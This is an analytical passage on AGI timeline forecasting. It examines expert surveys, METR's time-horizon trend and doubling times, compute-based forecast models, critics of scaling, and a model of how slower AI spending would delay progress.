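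Panelists have revised their views only slightly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, to rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are level 7 and the rise of humans is level 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### What the dates assume about money

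The headline forecasts do not isolate the effect of a funding downturn. AI Impacts asks respondents to assume no major negative disruption to science, and leaves them to decide whether a collapse in AI investment would count. Respondents who count it gave a date that assumes no crash. Others may expect science as a whole to carry on through a crash, and may already have allowed for one in their dates. The published average combines these answers and they cannot be separated, so moving the 2042 date back to account for a downturn would count the downturn twice for some respondents.

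The dependence on money is plainer for individual tasks. Grace and colleagues call a task feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", so fewer tasks qualify when those labs have less to spend.

The LEAP question, as the institute describes it, is not conditional on whether a disruption occurs, so each panelist's date should already account for the chance of a crash. If a crash happened, a consistent panelist would move the date later. How much later depends on how likely the panelist had thought a crash was and how much they think money matters, and neither can be inferred from the published medians. Superforecasters expected less AI revenue than the companies have earned. A fall from today's level might therefore bring the industry's finances closer to what some of them had assumed when they gave their dates, which would be a reason to revise less.

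Any survey taken soon after a funding crash would need to be interpreted cautiously. After an exciting year for AI, researchers moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence 13 years earlier but barely changed their forecasts for specific tasks. A gloomy year might just as easily move the date later, before anyone knew whether research had slowed.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters ask how timelines would change under different levels of investment. A panel could give one date assuming that AI spending halves by 2028 and another assuming that it keeps growing. Spending is most likely to halve if the models have disappointed, so panelists told that it halves will infer that research has gone badly and add years for that too. The difference between the two dates would therefore overstate the effect of money. To isolate that effect, the question would have to specify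 a cause unrelated to AI, such as a banking crisis.

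## Extrapolated trends and the dispute over reading them forward

Extrapolation relies on measurements of how fast AI systems have improved, rather than on the opinions that surveys collect, and assumes that the improvement will continue. The best-known trend is in METR's time horizon, which has been doubling every few months. If that trend continues, AI systems will be able to do a month of a programmer's work sometime between early 2027 and 2030, depending on the assumed doubling time and the required success rate.

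### How METR measures the time horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, the test suite METR (2026) released in January, contains 228 tasks. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each is self-contained, so someone with no prior context could start on it. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, times them, and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

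For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, $p$, to the time $t$ that the task takes a human:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

When $t=h$ the chance is exactly 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time:

$$t_{80}=h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

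A model that sometimes fails at easy tasks has a shallow slope, and its 80% horizon may be a small fraction of its 50% horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task in human time, not how long the system works, and that AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. The person in the comparison is new to the project, like a freelancer on her first day. The system also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

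| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
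| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | very wide |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | on METR's chart from May 2026 | at least 16 hours | unreliable |

The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from the January release. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from a March post on modelling assumptions, in which METR (2026) also explains that its fitting procedure had mistakenly penalised steep slopes. This made the curves too shallow and the strongest models' 50% horizons too long. The correction on 3 March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the table somewhat overstates the horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

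The figure for Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). When METR added the model to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the suite has too few hard tasks left. No task takes longer than 30 hours, only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR has human times for just five of those. Once a model passes most of the long tasks, a few results can change its horizon by hours. Opus 4.6 was already near this limit. Excluding METR's public tasks cuts its horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it did unusually well on a few public optimisation tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

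METR has since added longer tasks. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

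### Which doubling time to use

According to METR's January release, the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to late 2025, with the oldest models' results carried over from the previous suite. The doubling time is 131 days when only models from 2023 onward are counted, and 89 days for those from 2024 onward.

A fourth figure, about four months, comes from forecasters' judgement. Two members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, had been using a doubling time of 5.5 months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that they changed it to 4 and 4.5 months after looking at METR's new suite and at newer models, including Opus 4.6.

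| Doubling time | Data behind it |
|---|---|
| 196 days (about 7 months) | Models from 2019 to late 2025 |
| 131 days (about 4 months) | Models from 2023 to late 2025 |
| 89 days (about 3 months) | Models from 2024 to late 2025 |
| 4 to 4.5 months | Two forecasters' estimates of the pace in April 2026 |

If the pace changed, the long window averages over the change, while the short window shows it. But the short window contains few models, so one lucky result affects its estimate more. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024. METR's 89-day figure covers both years, but it uses a newer task suite and includes models released after he wrote.

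The choice of tasks makes a large difference to the estimated trend. When METR changed its suite, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the horizons of leading models moved from one to four hours during 2025, a range in which the original suite had 14 tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* adds that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released 15 months later and was obviously better.

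These are good reasons to distrust comparisons between neighbouring models, but the trend over several years is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount does not affect the doubling time. However, the check could not rule out that METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time.

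### From twelve hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours. Starting from the 12 hours of Opus 4.6, the number of doublings needed is

$$n=\log_2\frac{167}{12}\approx 3.8$$

At four months per doubling, this takes about 15 months from February 2026. At seven months, it takes about 27.

Many forecasters prefer an 80% success rate because a system that fails half the time at month-long projects would be frustrating to work with. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is only a little over an hour. If we take it to be 70 minutes, a working month is about 7.2 doublings away.

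| Success rate required | Doublings | At 89 days each | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.8 | January 2027 | May 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 80% | 7.2 | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |

The stricter requirement adds $2/\beta$ doublings. For Opus 4.6 that is about 3.4 doublings, which would take more than a year even at four months each. Starting instead from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, which Todd used in his comparison of forecasts, moves the date only from mid-2028 to spring 2028 with four-month doublings.

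Errors in the starting point affect the forecast less than the doubling time and whether it stays constant. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 is smaller than METR's estimate by a factor of 2.3, reaching a given horizon takes 1.2 more doublings, which delays the date by five months at the faster pace and eight at the slower one.

The kind of work matters most when extrapolating these trends. METR's follow-up studies found that horizons also grow exponentially in other fields, but METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If a field's horizon is a thousand times shorter than programming's, it is about ten doublings behind, or more than three years at one doubling every four months.

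METR's trend line plots progress against time and doesn't account for spending. The companies whose models are on the chart have been spending more every year, and Sarma and colleagues report that the computing used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Anyone who extends the line to 2028 therefore assumes that whatever drove it, including rising spending, will continue.

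### Forecasts based on computing power

Compute-based models make the role of money explicit. In simplified form, they look for the first year in which

$$A(t)\times P(t)\times S(t)\ \ge\ R$$

The left-hand side is again effective compute. $A$ is the efficiency of the methods, and training compute is now split into spending, $S$, and the amount of calculation a dollar buys, $P$. $R$ is the effective compute that AGI requires. Forecasters can project the left-hand side from past trends, but nobody knows $R$.

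Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates $R$ from biology. The human brain is the one working example of general intelligence, so she used estimates of its computing capacity as an anchor and asked when developers could afford a comparable amount. Her median date was about 2050, with substantial probability in the 2030s and 2040s.

Sarma and colleagues point out that estimates of the brain's capacity vary by orders of magnitude, and that nobody has shown that matching it would yield AGI. An error in $R$ matters more when effective compute grows more slowly. If $R$ is a thousand times larger than expected, the date moves back by about four years when effective compute grows fivefold a year, but by 20 years when it doubles every two years. Cotra's forecast extends the trend in hardware investment, so a lasting cut in spending would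 both postpone her date and make it more sensitive to $R$, the number she was least sure of.

Computing budgets grew and algorithms improved faster than she had assumed, and analysts who put newer trends into models of this kind get central estimates around 2030. The estimates changed because of revisions to $A$ and $S$, not because of new findings about the brain.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop in which AI systems take over part of AI research, which improves $A$ and $P$ and so produces better AI systems. Its main settings are how readily AI can replace human researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper, and how fast training becomes more efficient. Under a wide range of these settings, the time between AI that slightly speeds up research and AI that can fully replace researchers is a few years, not decades. The forecast depends mostly on the first setting, which is about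 as uncertain as Cotra's brain estimates. Investment matters in two ways in such a model, because a company needs chips to train its systems and more chips to run them as researchers.

### The AI Futures model and its forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project's model is the most closely watched successor to these two, partly because its developers publish their revisions. It forecasts a series of milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, when a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. After that comes "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than top experts at virtually all tasks.

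The model originally used METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. He adopted a faster doubling time and, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, reduced the 80% time horizon he thought the milestone required from three years of work to one.

Going from 70 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 10.7 doublings, which at a constant four months each would end in the autumn of 2029. His date of mid-2028 requires the doublings to become shorter as the systems improve. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people strongly disagree about how much shorter they will become, and that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

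In August they therefore added two other ways of locating the milestone. They prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. They estimate how fast (uplift − 1) doubles and extend that trend to the level of an Automated Coder. The other measure, revenue, is risky to rely on in a downturn, because customers might cut their budgets while the models kept improving. A forecast based on revenue would then wrongly indicate a technical slowdown.

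At that point, Kokotajlo gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, he and his colleagues all thought it would probably arrive during 2027. The main reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's figures that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speedup below 4%.

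Lifland and colleagues then kept only the runs of their model that matched the new figure, and the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods start from the same company's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The model had also given the new figure a probability below 4%, so it may have a fault that filtering its runs cannot remove. Lifland and colleagues looked for one and came to no strong conclusion.

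METR's evidence includes scores for every model Anthropic has built, including three unreleased ones, and the trend line through these scores became about twice as steep around October 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR concluded extra computing power was not the cause. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Mowshowitz expects very fast progress, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

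The group has been less optimistic about money than its dates suggest. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. They also expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow. The November forecasts assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but a market crash would not be deliberate, so strictly speaking the forecasts should already allow for the chance of one.

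### Whether the measured tasks resemble real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Developers can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries repeatedly and its successful attempts shape its later behaviour. It is harder to train a model this way to choose a research direction, because nobody may know for a year whether the choice was good. The research organisation Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress might not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

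Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's suite. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, they are shorter than on the suite by a factor of two or three. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 20 equals 17 months of progress and a factor of three equals about six. If the Redwood estimate is right, METR's trend line is roughly half a year ahead of ordinary company work, which is a small error for a forecast of this kind.

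The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the error is much larger and growing each month, whereas Redwood estimates that it is roughly steady. He compares the extrapolations with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could do with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. But Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has released less, and METR found the acceleration at Anthropic. Each side may therefore be right about the companies it has looked at.

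METR's November evaluations included tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results. The results weaken the case for expecting automated researchers within months, since deciding what is worth testing is a large part of research. But METR also estimated that Anthropic was moving twice as fast with models of roughly this kind, so research can evidently speed up a lot before AI has good judgement.

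*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection to talk of exponential progress. It argues that such talk requires a scale on which every step is the same size, as a degree is on a thermometer, and that AI capability has no such scale. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may be a larger or smaller advance than going from 50-hour tasks to 100-hour tasks. The objection counts against saying that AI is getting "exponentially smarter", but it counts less against forecasting that a system will complete a particular month-long task by a particular date, because that forecast does not require equal steps.

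### Whether current methods are enough

Several prominent critics doubt that the measured trend leads to AGI. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argues that language models that generate text piece by piece cannot reach human-level intelligence. According to Sarma and colleagues, he thinks they lack a model of how the world works, grounding in the senses, and the ability to plan. He proposes systems that learn abstract representations of the world by observing it, without having to predict every next word. He objects to the method more than to the date. In 2024 he expected human-level AI to take "several years if not a decade", possibly much longer, and the short end of that range is well before the expert panel's 2050.

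Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, has "never really bought into this scaling argument". Early in 2026 he told the Hindustan Times (*AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*) that the field is stuck training circuits when it should be developing systems based on more expressive computer programs, which he said would need far less data and energy. He also said that current technology cannot earn the return investors are demanding, and that the AI bubble will burst unless researchers make breakthroughs that nobody can predict.

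Believers in scaling reply that performance has improved predictably as computing and data have grown by several orders of magnitude, and that nobody has given a principled reason why this should stop at any particular point. The supply of good human-written text may run out between 2026 and 2032, but developers can generate synthetic data and improve their training methods. It is still unclear whether synthetic data can fully replace human text.

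The results of 2026 favour the believers on several points. After ARC-AGI-3 scores rose between March and September, it's hard to argue that such systems cannot plan, or that progress had stalled when Russell spoke. The games use simple pictures, so they don't test LeCun's point about the senses. They also cannot show that scale alone was enough, since the systems that play them also depend on reinforcement learning and memory software. A critic who asked for "something more than scaling" in 2022 could claim that developers have since supplied some of it.

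Tests have often failed to stay hard for AI models. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the best models rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, close to the roughly 90% that experts score. Scores on a harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam, started at around 8% and had reached 37% by early 2026. Sarma and colleagues describe many tests that designers expected to challenge models for years but that models mastered within months. They also note that answers leak into training data and that developers optimise for whatever the tests measure. Rising scores show that a test is within reach, but they are therefore weaker evidence of the general ability its designers had in mind.

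Gary Marcus, whose 2022 essay bore the title "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", is among the most sceptical of these critics. One of the usual complaints from this side is brittleness, which METR's curve can express in numbers. At a 99% success rate, the curve fitted to Opus 4.6 implies a horizon of about 19 seconds:

$$t_{99}=h\left(\tfrac{1}{99}\right)^{1/\beta}\approx 19\ \text{seconds}$$

Reaching a working month from there would take 15 doublings, or five years at one doubling every four months. A forecaster who requires AGI to be as dependable as a good employee could accept METR's trend and still not expect AGI before 2031.

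METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them properly would take many more tasks. The 19-second figure should not be taken literally, since the fit is very sensitive to a few failures on very easy tasks. When METR refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon rose to over two hours. The same formula then gives a 99% horizon of four or five minutes, which moves the extrapolated date more than a year earlier. METR also expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. Brittleness is therefore a strong argument for later dates, but not evidence that progress has stopped.

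In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, lists abilities that AI agents still lack. He argues that they cannot yet replace an employee, partly because they do not keep learning on the job. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, which is consistent with his argument. Other gaps have narrowed since. GPT-6 Astra completes most of the tasks on a computer-use test, and its ARC-AGI-3 results improved greatly when software preserved its earlier reasoning. Preserving reasoning helps within a game, but it isn't the same as getting better at a job over several months. Of the abilities on Karpathy's list, continual learning has the least evidence of progress.

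Some critics go further and suspect that current systems cannot invent the methods that would replace them. If so, automating AI research would mostly speed up work on a design that can only improve so far, and people would still have to make the next conceptual advance. METR's finding that models design poor evaluations is consistent with this view but falls short of proving it, because designing an evaluation and inventing an architecture are different kinds of work, and models have improved quickly at tasks they were recently bad at.

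### The argument from slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that extrapolating capability is the wrong way to predict AI's effect on society. Before a new technology can have that effect, firms have to deal with regulation and liability, train staff and reorganise. Economists describe a "productivity J-curve", in which businesses spend years on complementary investments before any gain appears in the statistics. A forecaster can accept this argument and still expect AGI-level systems soon.

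Sarma and colleagues collect evidence that useful tools don't automatically produce more output. In a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but substantially worse work on tasks beyond them. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers were 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. In Denmark, researchers found that AI had hardly any effect on the labour market up to early 2024.

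All of this evidence comes from systems that are well out of date, and the AI companies' faster-than-expected revenue growth suggests that businesses have since found more uses for AI. But customers can pay for a tool long before it makes them more productive, so revenue measures adoption better than economic effect. The METR trial is still a reason for caution about the AI Futures Project's methods, one of which extrapolates from how much faster AI company staff say they work. Lifland and colleagues concede that these self-reports may be too optimistic.

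Advocates of rapid diffusion reply that sufficiently capable AI could learn how a particular company works and help the company adopt it, and that firms that held back would lose business to those that didn't. No one can test this yet, because it concerns systems much better than today's. Using such systems would still require machines, buildings and regulators' permission in some fields, so the argument is strongest for office work and weakest for construction or medicine.

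### Which of these disputes are factual

Sarma and colleagues divide the disagreement into three parts: whether current methods can reach AGI, how fast AGI would spread through the economy, and how fast capabilities would grow once AI matched people at important intellectual tasks. People who think current methods can reach AGI generally expect it between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Those who think deep learning needs targeted improvements tend toward the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and those who think it needs replacing say the 2050s or later. People who doubt that AGI would spread quickly may accept any of these dates but expect economic transformation in the 2040s or later.

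The dispute over current methods is factual and the easiest to make progress on. Sarma and colleagues propose watching what happens when a single training run costs $10 billion or more. Higher benchmark scores would settle little, because both sides already expect them. The useful evidence would be whether the new models can handle unfamiliar problems, reason about cause and effect, and stay on course through long tasks. Critics could always say that a problem was not unfamiliar enough, but naming the test beforehand, as Marcus has done with his definition of AGI, leaves less room for that objection.

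How quickly the capability would spread through the economy is also a factual question, but the evidence that would settle it can only come after the capability exists. Some forecasters are predicting when AGI will arrive and others when it will affect the economy, so part of their apparent disagreement is not about facts.

The speed of further gains is the most frustrating case because much of the relevant evidence exists but isn't public. AI companies know how much of their research their models do and how much faster it goes as a result. They also have an interest in how outsiders judge that contribution, which makes redactions like those in METR's report on Anthropic hard to assess. Even with the evidence, people would need to agree on definitions before they could settle the question. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures a "takeoff" by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence.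 The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls it slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. If capabilities advanced quickly inside a laboratory while the economy grew slowly, the two definitions could give opposite answers.

A funding downturn would remove some of this evidence. If no company could afford a $10 billion training run, nobody would learn how a model of that size handles unfamiliar problems. Critics of current methods would see the resulting slowdown as confirmation, while believers would attribute it to a lack of compute. A trend line plotted by date, like METR's, cannot show whether progress slowed because the methods stopped improving or because funding fell. To find out, researchers would have to compare models trained with the same amount of compute.

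## A model of how slower spending would delay progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) relates METR's time horizon to the computing power a company uses for research. In its model, halving the growth of research computing halves the growth of the time horizon. The model assumes that better methods come from running more experiments, which takes computing power, and that extra researchers, human or artificial, would not make up for a shortage of it. If these assumptions are wrong, a downturn would probably delay progress less than the model implies.

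### From computing power to time horizon

The model has two equations. The first is

$$Y=F(AC)$$

$Y$ is METR's 50% time horizon in minutes. $C$ is training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), and $A$ is the efficiency of the methods, so $AC$ is effective compute. $F$ is the function that turns effective compute into a time horizon, and Whitfill and colleagues assume only that it is smooth.

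The second equation describes how the methods improve over time $t$, in years:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda},\qquad \lambda,\beta>0$$

Here $E$ is experimental compute, not effective compute as in the first section. The exponent $\lambda$ sets how much extra experiments help. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling $E$ doubles the rate of improvement. If it is smaller, doubling $E$ raises the rate by less. The exponent $\beta$ sets how much harder ideas become to find as methods improve. The equation follows a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

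Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of the methods, which is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. If a company ran the same amount of experiments every year, $A$ would keep rising, but its growth rate would keep falling. For the growth rate to hold steady, $E^{\lambda}$ has to grow as fast as $A^{\beta}$, which means that

$$g_A=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

where $g$ stands for a growth rate. In the long run, then, the pace at which methods improve depends on how fast experimental compute is growing, not on how much of it there is. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that, with compute growing as quickly as it has been, half of any gap from this steady rate closes within months.

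They also assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, so that both grow at the same rate, $g$. The two equations then combine into

$$g_Y=\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. The 1 in the brackets represents larger training runs, and $\lambda/\beta$ represents the better methods that come from more experiments.

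Whitfill and colleagues put $\varepsilon$ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$ at OpenAI. With these values, a company that doubles its research compute doubles $C$ and eventually raises $A$ by a factor of 1.93. Effective compute rises 3.9-fold, and the time horizon becomes 1.85 times as long. Almost half of this gain comes from better methods, so a forecaster who counted only the smaller training runs would underestimate the effect of a spending cut by about half.

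The growth rates are strictly proportional only if $\varepsilon$ stays constant. The time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, which the equation allows only if $\varepsilon$ was constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute will halve the growth rate of the horizon.

### What the test covers

Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The versions within each family differ in size, but their developers trained them with nearly the same methods, so $A$ is fixed within each family. If the model is right, plotting the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

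They inferred the Qwen horizons from scores on other benchmarks and tested the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. This gave 30 data points across about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single slope fitted to all of them had an R-squared of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The trend flattened a little at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. Adjusting for this raised the R-squared to 0.949.

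Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive, since it comes from only two families and the points still bend slightly. The bend could mean that each extra unit of compute extends the horizon by less than the last. A company would then need more compute to reach a given horizon, and a slowdown would cause a longer delay. In a version of the forecast that allows for this, the slowdown delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

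A more serious limitation is that the test supports only the first equation. Comparing systems trained with the same methods cannot show how researchers find new methods. The way companies use their chips gives some support to the second equation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. A company would be unlikely to use its chips this way if experiments did not help. But this doesn't show that staff are unimportant. Whitfill and another economist, Cheryl Wu, had earlier tried to estimate whether researchers can substitute for experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive.

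Whitfill and colleagues also tried adding human researchers to the second equation. If the workforce keeps growing at its old rate while compute growth halves, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff numbers had been growing much more slowly than compute. In a real downturn, companies would probably slow their hiring too, which would bring the figure back toward 50%.

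Cunningham and colleagues suggest two ways AI companies could settle the matter. A company could give its teams random amounts of staff and computing and compare their results, though this would be expensive. It could also ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

### The projection for OpenAI

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's planned computing costs up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. To convert dollars into FLOP, they assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. They also assumed that growth after 2030 would continue at the rate planned for 2029–2030. Under this plan, OpenAI's compute grows about as fast as before until 2028 and then more slowly.

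The 50% horizon then reaches one month in 2033, where the old trend would have got there in 2029. The 80% horizon reaches one month seven years later than on the old trend. It suffers more because it is further behind, so more of its doublings take place after the slowdown begins. If a milestone is $n$ doublings away when growth slows, and the doubling time rises from $D$ to $D'$, then

$$\text{delay}=n\,(D'-D)$$

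The same slowdown therefore costs a forecaster with a demanding definition of AGI more years than one with an easy definition.

Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as mainly illustrative, and OpenAI's plans can change. But a larger plan would not necessarily remove the slowdown, because the model depends on how fast compute grows. If OpenAI doubled every figure in the 2025 plan, its horizon would be nearly twice as long at any given date. That would put it about seven months ahead on the old trend, and further ahead once doublings take longer, but growth would still slow in 2028.

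To avoid this, spending has to keep multiplying. In *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025), Todd divides the historical growth of training compute into spending, which rose 2.5-fold a year, the processing power of chips, which rose 1.3-fold a year, and better adaptation of chips to AI, which he estimates added another 1.3-fold a year. Five years of 2.5-fold growth would raise spending almost 100-fold. A bigger spending plan can postpone the slowdown by a year or two, but it is hard to see how any plan could postpone it for long unless AI earned enough to cover the spending.

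### Halved growth and flat spending

A simpler way to use the model is to start from the old trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months. Whitfill and colleagues observe that OpenAI's compute grew at nearly the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year. In the model, if compute growth halves, the horizon doubles every 14 months.

Now suppose that a company's research spending stops growing. It spends the same amount on computing every year, so its compute grows only as fast as chips improve. Todd's figure for the growth in chips' processing power is 1.3-fold a year. If chip prices stay the same, a given calculation becomes about 23% cheaper each year, and the time horizon doubles every 32 months. If the company also keeps adapting chips to AI at the rate Todd assumes, its compute grows 1.7-fold a year and the time horizon doubles every 16 months.

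The table applies these doubling times to the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, as if growth had slowed that month.

| Research compute | Horizon doubles every | One working month at 50% | One working month at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as before | 7 months | Spring 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| Grows half as fast | 14 months | Mid-2030 | Mid-2034 |
| Flat spending, better and better-adapted chips | 16 months | Early 2031 | Mid-2035 |
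| Flat spending, better chips only | 32 months | Early 2036 | Early 2045 |

The gaps between the rows are more informative than the dates, because a downturn that began later would start from a longer horizon. Flat spending adds five to 15 years to the time AI needs to reach 80% success on tasks that take a person a working month, depending on how fast computing is assumed to get cheaper. That assumption therefore matters about as much to the forecast as the size of the cut.

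These cases assume that a company rents its computing by the year. A company that buys its chips is less affected when spending stops growing, because flat capital expenditure still adds new chips to the ones it already owns. The imaginary developer from the first section spent 400 on chips in its latest year and owned computing worth 700. Suppose it keeps spending 400 a year, and each year's chips do 30% more calculation per dollar than the last.

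| Year of flat spending | Computing added | Computing owned | Growth | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520 | 1,220 | 74% | 15 months |
| 2 | 676 | 1,896 | 55% | 19 months |
| 3 | 879 | 2,775 | 46% | 22 months |
| 4 | 1,142 | 3,917 | 41% | 24 months |

The stock grows by a smaller percentage every year, approaching the 30% that comes from better chips. The slowdown therefore gets worse for years after spending stops rising, and retiring old chips would make it worse still. A developer that rents has no stock of its own to soften the slowdown, although rents might fall by more than usual in a downturn because other customers would be cutting back too.

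### Whether compute explains the speed-up since 2024

The model assumes a steady doubling time of seven months, but the horizon has doubled every three to four months since 2024. If the horizon's growth is still proportional to that of compute, the growth of research compute must have sped up just as much. Research compute would have had to grow about eightfold a year to account for a four-month doubling time, and about 17-fold for METR's doubling time of 89 days.

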